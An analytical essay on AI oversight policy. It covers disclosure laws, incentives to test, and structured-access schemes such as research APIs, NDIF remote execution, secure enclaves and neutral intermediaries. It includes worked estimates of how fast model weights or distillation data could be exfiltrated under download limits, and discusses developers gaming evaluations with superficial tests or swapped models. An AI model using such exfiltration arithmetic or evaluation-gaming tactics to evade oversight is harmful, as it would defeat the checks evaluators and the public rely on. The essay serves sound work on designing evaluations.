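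Safety groups opposed the draft's limits on the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. If Congress copied the states' exemption for trade secrets and stopped the states from changing it, only Congress could enact Hattingh's proposals.

A few days before the draft came out, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Illinois has prepared for a stricter federal law by letting developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits that are at least about as strict.

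### Can forced disclosure discourage testing?

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory disclosure gives firms less reason to test, so whether it benefits the public depends on how much testing falls.

Suppose there are 100 models and half of them are dangerous. If disclosure is voluntary, developers test 60, publish the 30 good results and hide the 30 bad ones. If disclosure is compulsory, they test only 20 and publish all the results, 10 good and 10 bad. The public then learns about 10 dangerous models instead of none, but developers also know about only 10, instead of 30 that they could have fixed. Compulsion is better unless developers usually fix the dangers they find in private.

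The law can also require testing, so that developers can't avoid bad results by choosing not to test. The EU requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A developer can be fined for not following its framework, but it writes that framework itself, so one that fears the results can promise very few tests.

A duty to test also leaves developers free to test badly, unless someone checks the tests. Suppose again that half of all models are dangerous, that a thorough test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and a superficial test catches 20%, and that neither gives false alarms. A developer that must publish the result has a reason to choose the superficial test, because it is more likely to find nothing. But 44% of the models that pass the superficial test are dangerous, compared with 17% of those that pass the thorough test and 50% of untested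 models.

Readers who can see how a developer ran its test can judge whether a clean result came from careful testing. If the developer redacts the method as a trade secret, they cannot. The exemption therefore weakens compulsory testing as well as compulsory disclosure. A duty to test works only if someone outside the company can see the method and say publicly when it is inadequate.

The AI Office can examine developers' methods. Illinois's auditors will see them too, but they will decide whether a developer followed the law, including its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. Cotra found that settled methods are lacking, and without them a developer could dispute an official's decision to reject its test.

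Confidential reporting gives developers less reason to avoid testing, because bad results go to officials and not to customers. California handles developers' summaries of internal risks this way. A developer may still worry that the state will sue or that the result will leak, but a confidential report does it less harm than news coverage would. However, the public has to trust officials to act on what they read. Starting in 2027, California will publish a yearly report on serious incidents that omits companies' names and anything that would compromise a trade secret.

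## Can structured access serve researchers without giving away the weights?

Disclosure laws can make developers publish documents, but a researcher who wants to study a model's internal activity needs the model itself. The simplest way to provide it is to share the weights, but a developer cannot take them back. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

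Structured access lets outsiders study a model while the developer or a third party keeps the weights. Researchers already use it for interpretability work on open-weight models, and in 2026 Google let outsiders test a closed model inside sealed hardware. Structured access protects weights well but does much less to protect training methods, which a researcher can remember.

### Lending the tool and keeping the design

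Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them a copy. It can also monitor how they use the model and withdraw access later.

Publishing only part of the information gives developers much less control than structured access does. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive replies. Users could either get no text or find substitute code online and get any text the model could produce.

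Shevlane mainly wanted to prevent misuse, but also suggested two ways for safety researchers to look inside a private model. In one, the researcher sends the developer an analysis program, and the developer runs it and returns the results. In the other, trusted researchers get deeper access through an online interface and promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane left open how closely researchers could look, for instance whether they could study single neurons or only whole layers.

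One objection is that developers would choose their own examiners and might prefer friendly ones. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set a minimum level of access for outside researchers, but until one of them does, developers decide how much access to give.

The table compares five forms of structured access.

| Arrangement | Research it permits | What can still leak | Who pays | Use on closed frontier models |
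|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Black-box tests, plus grey-box work if the developer offers extra signals | Answers that rivals can distil, and clues to the design | The researcher, sometimes with free credits | Common, but usually with few extra signals |
| Remote execution of code | Most interpretability work | Any internal data the researcher may download | Public funds, for open models | No public example |
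| Work on the developer's premises | Whatever the developer lets visitors see | Methods that visitors remember | Often the evaluator, with equipment from the developer | METR at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Secure enclave | So far, tests with secret questions | Approved results, and anything exposed by flaws in the hardware or software | Whichever side starts the enclave | Two tests of a small Gemini model |
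| Independent intermediary | Potentially all of the above | Anything the intermediary loses or reveals | Undecided | No public example |

### Research APIs

Most outside evaluators test closed models through the developer's API. Bucknall and colleagues report that some get higher query limits, lower prices or custom fine-tuning, but that their access otherwise resembles a customer's.

A better research API could return token probabilities and give each version of a model an arbitrary identification number. The number would contain no information about the design, but two laboratories could use it to confirm that they had tested the same version. That would make results easier to reproduce, provided the developer kept old versions running.

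Evaluators would still have to trust that the test results apply to the model customers use. A developer could submit a more cautious version for testing than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues think cryptography might eventually prove that the tested model and the sold model are the same.

Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities to recover part of a closed model, so sharing them also carries a risk. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that legal agreements with evaluators could control this risk, and that software might detect the systematic sampling such attacks rely on. A developer could therefore offer probabilities to registered researchers and still hide them from ordinary customers.

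### Running a researcher's code on a distant model

An API with extra signals is still too limited for most interpretability research. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, instead runs researchers' own code on large open-weight models it hosts, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF uses national computing resources, including the DeltaAI cluster, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

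Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how an experiment works:

1. The researcher writes code on an ordinary computer, using a tool called NNsight, to mark where the experiment should read or change the model's activity.
2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", which lists the researcher's operations and where each one connects to the model's own calculations.
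3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which has already loaded the model.
4. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the marked points.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, the researcher gives a small Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of the output, so the model might write "lie" where it would have written "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code, and the researcher doesn't need to store or run the weights.

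Researchers can also calculate gradients, change weights for the length of an experiment and train small additional models. Many people can share one copy of a model because NDIF keeps their experiments apart. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also lets its staff study large models remotely, but it costs more because each user needs a separate copy of the model.

Remote execution also makes experiments easier to reproduce. One laboratory can send its intervention graph to another as a file, and the second laboratory can run it on the same model without buying hardware.

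Researchers need this help even with open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by the end of that period. Some researchers probably chose small models because they are easier to understand, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think cost and engineering difficulty also explain the gap.

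NDIF does not host closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt the same approach and keep their parameters secret if they added protections. NDIF users work with a copy of the parameters, which prevents them from damaging the original but does not hide the parameters. NNsight also requires an outline of the model on the researcher's computer, which would reveal a closed model's architecture. A developer would have to disguise the outline and control which values could leave its servers.

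### How much does an output limit protect?

A host can limit how much data researchers download. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) argues that with a low limit, copying a very large model would take months or years, and an attentive host would notice the attempt.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has 2,000 gigabytes of weights. If researchers can download 1 gigabyte a day, copying all the weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and by then the model would be worth very little.

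A thief could cut the time to 500 days by compressing each weight to half a byte, and to 25 days by also using 20 accounts, each with its own limit. The limit therefore has to apply to all users combined, or at least to any who might be cooperating.

A limit of 1 gigabyte a day would still allow a good deal of research. If a layer's activity for one token consists of 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, a researcher could download the activity for about 31,000 tokens a day. Some interpretability methods need data from many millions of tokens, but the researcher could run those on the host's machines and download only the results, as NNsight already allows.

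The same limit protects other secrets much less well, as the table shows.

| What a thief might take | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2,000 GB | 2,000 days |
| All the weights, compressed to half a byte each | 500 GB | 500 days |
| 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, for distillation | 64 GB | 64 days |
| The final layer, with 16,000 × 100,000 weights | 3.2 GB | About 3 days |
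| A page describing a training method | A few kilobytes | Less than a second's share of the limit |

At four bytes per token, the answers would take up 64 gigabytes. The number of answers matches the number in the campaigns that Anthropic reported, so a limit that protects the weights for years could allow distillation on that scale within about two months. A developer that wants to prevent distillation needs a separate limit on text.

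Download limits can't protect what a researcher remembers. A researcher who learns which mixture of training data worked best can write it down at home, and that fact could be worth more to a rival than several gigabytes of weights. To protect this information, developers can restrict what researchers see, bind them by contract, or delay access until the method is out of date.

### Working on the developer's premises

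Evaluators who work on site, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, see more of a developer's information than other evaluators do, so they can also leave knowing more of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends showing the most sensitive material on site to only some members of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. The auditors would need a reason to trust the summary, especially if the developer built the system that wrote it.

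Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for the danger that someone could learn enough about a developer's training methods to build a similar model. Their example is a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. But an employee has far more time and access than a visiting evaluator. Hurel and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical.

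On-site work takes a lot of time from both researchers and developers. METR's longest visit to Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, and Anthropic's employees had to answer METR's questions. Few university groups could spare that much time, and a developer could not host a hundred such groups.

Other researchers also cannot check the results without permission to see the same documents. The developer's control over publication therefore does more harm here than with remote execution, where an outsider could at least repeat the experiment.

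### When the evaluator also has secrets

Evaluators often need to hide their tests from the developer. If the tests end up in training data, a model can score well because it has already seen the answers. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information.

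A developer that knows the test can also prepare for it. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to use weaker emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model, so it would not need to detect the test.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of four sets of information. Let *P*<sub>D</sub> be what the developer wants to hide and *R*<sub>D</sub> what it needs to learn from the evaluator. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> be the same for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

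*P*<sub>D</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>D</sub> ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need to see the model's internal activity, while the developer may want to read the evaluator's questions to check that they stay within the agreed rules.

An ordinary API favours the developer, which can record every question an evaluator sends. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but an evaluator cannot check that they keep this promise. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

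Secrecy can also make an evaluation worse. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the evaluators' methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access and better information about the model, without giving up their independence.

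### An enclave evaluation, step by step

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that exists only while the enclave is running. The chip also signs a hash of the software inside, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Checking this signed hash is called attestation.

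Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the enclave's fingerprint to make sure it is running that program before sending a number.

An AI evaluation is harder because the programs may be secret as well as the data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that even secret code consists of simple operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code while software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

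The evaluation uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit organisation OpenMined, and has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer and pays for it. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks for the enclave's signed fingerprint and compares it with the one it expects.
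4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side shares a mock version of its material, such as invented questions, so that the other can write and test its code.
5. Each side sends its real material and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and the confirmation that those parts use only approved operations. The enclave runs nothing until both sides agree.
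7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side they chose in advance, and shuts down.

The model runs on the evaluator's questions only inside the enclave, which hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. The evaluator can also receive the model's answers without the developer seeing them.

Under this process, a developer can still reject the evaluator's code at step 6, but it has to decide before anyone knows the result. If only the evaluator receives the results, the developer cannot selectively suppress the bad ones unless a separate contract lets it review them before publication.

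### From five rows of data to a real model

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of AISI's tests, so neither side risked a real secret. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture.

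With everyone on one call, the trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, writing, reviewing and approving what to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) also argues that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler procedures as well as better technology.

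In August 2026 Google put a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that previously either evaluators had to reveal their questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

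According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers. Trask and colleagues say an enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead.

The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the full method requires. AVERI went ahead knowing it could not inspect everything or check it against an approved list, because Google could not rewrite all of its code with open-source components in time. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not conspiring against the user, but here the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested. The 2024 trial avoided that problem by using Microsoft's cloud.

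Attestation also does not show that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. To show this, the developer would have to publish a fingerprint of the weights and prove that its public service runs a model with the same fingerprint.

Larger models will be harder to test. Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. The timing of messages between those chips could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger groups of chips next.

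Both trials tested models through their answers. The 2024 team suggested adding NNsight, which could let evaluators study a model's internal activity inside an enclave. The developer would then need to limit what an evaluator's program returns, because the program could otherwise return the weights a little at a time.

Charities have paid for much of the development. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10,943,400 over two years from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

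### A neutral host

An independent intermediary could settle the same conflict with less new technology. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral organisation that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. Without showing the developer the questions, it could confirm that the evaluator had followed the rules. It could also confirm which version of the model the evaluator had tested.

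Shevlane had proposed a similar central hub for many developers' models, where experts would decide who could use each one and how. This would help keep developers from favoring friendly researchers, because they would no longer choose who gets access. Bau hopes that several hosts will eventually join NDIF's network, including some with no commercial interest in the models.

Developers would have to give up some control, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult. An intermediary that stored several companies' weights would also attract thieves, since one break-in could expose them all. It could reduce that risk by supervising enclaves on other companies' machines instead.

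Someone would also have to pay for computing. If each of the 25 chips in the earlier example costs $3 an hour to rent, one copy of the model costs $75 an hour, or $657,000 a year. A hundred research groups sharing that copy would pay about $6,600 each, not counting staff, security and the extra memory needed to run experiments. A single university group would struggle to pay the full $657,000, but a government research programme could afford it.

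### Who gets in, and on what terms

Developers and evaluators still negotiate most access case by case. In a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard. They consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project.

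The table shows some of the study's ratings of how much each kind of access adds to each risk. A dash means the study gives no rating.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Learning to build a similar one | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High |
| Reading weights and internal activity | High | Medium | – | Medium |
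| Changing weights and internal activity | Medium | – | High | High |
| Seeing training data | – | High | Medium | Low |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model carries the most. Their ratings are expert judgements of how much each kind of access would help an attacker. The ratings don't estimate how likely an attack is, so a developer cannot use them to calculate its expected loss from a leak.

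Several of the study's recommendations are sensible and easy to implement, such as logins that expire automatically and systems that prevent researchers from exporting files. Others could hurt evaluators. If the developer reviews logs of their sessions, it can see their tests, which enclaves are meant to prevent. The study also lists non-compete clauses covering intellectual property. If developers wrote these broadly, a small evaluation group might be unable to work for more than one of them.

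*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes standard terms for a different purpose, checking a whole company's safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance. The first, which it recommends for all frontier developers, matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more private information and relies less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out any serious deception by the company.

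The paper also proposes rules to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An independent body would check the auditors, much as an American board oversees the firms that audit public companies. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI. Those organisations would gain business from the paper's proposals, but these rules would also constrain them.

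Under the proposal, the public might see only a summary or redacted version of an audit, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. This would serve people who need a reliable verdict, but it would do little for a doctoral student with a new idea about how models represent lies, because auditors work through agreed questions, which wouldn't include the student's.

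### What easier terms did for mouse research

Biologists' experience with genetically engineered mice suggests that giving outside researchers access matters. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on the OncoMouse, which was engineered to develop cancer, and on Cre-lox, a method for switching genes on or off in particular tissues. DuPont's terms restricted how scientists could share the mice and gave the company a claim on commercial products from their research. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, negotiated agreements that gave academics cheaper access on simple, standard terms.

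Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and three other economists studied the effects by linking individual mice to the papers that first described them and counting how often later papers cited those papers each year. They compared the change in citations for mice covered by the agreements with the change over the same years for other kinds of laboratory mice. This comparison removes the effect of any general growth in mouse research.

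Citations to papers on the covered mice rose significantly compared with citations to papers on other mice. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not worked with those mice before, and the later papers explored a wider range of topics. This suggests that easier terms did more than help existing users work faster.

Citations are a rough measure of research. Structured access to closed AI models could also have a smaller effect than access to DuPont's mice did, because scientists could keep and breed the mice in their own laboratories, whereas a researcher with structured access depends on the host every day. But NDIF already provides free, standard access without individual negotiations, and a developer could offer something similar for an older closed model before risking its newest one.

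DuPont agreed to the new terms with an organisation that could bargain for thousands of scientists. Outside evaluators of AI have little bargaining power, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, because a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away. A public funder that paid for a shared research service could negotiate for all the evaluators and make standard access a condition of its support.
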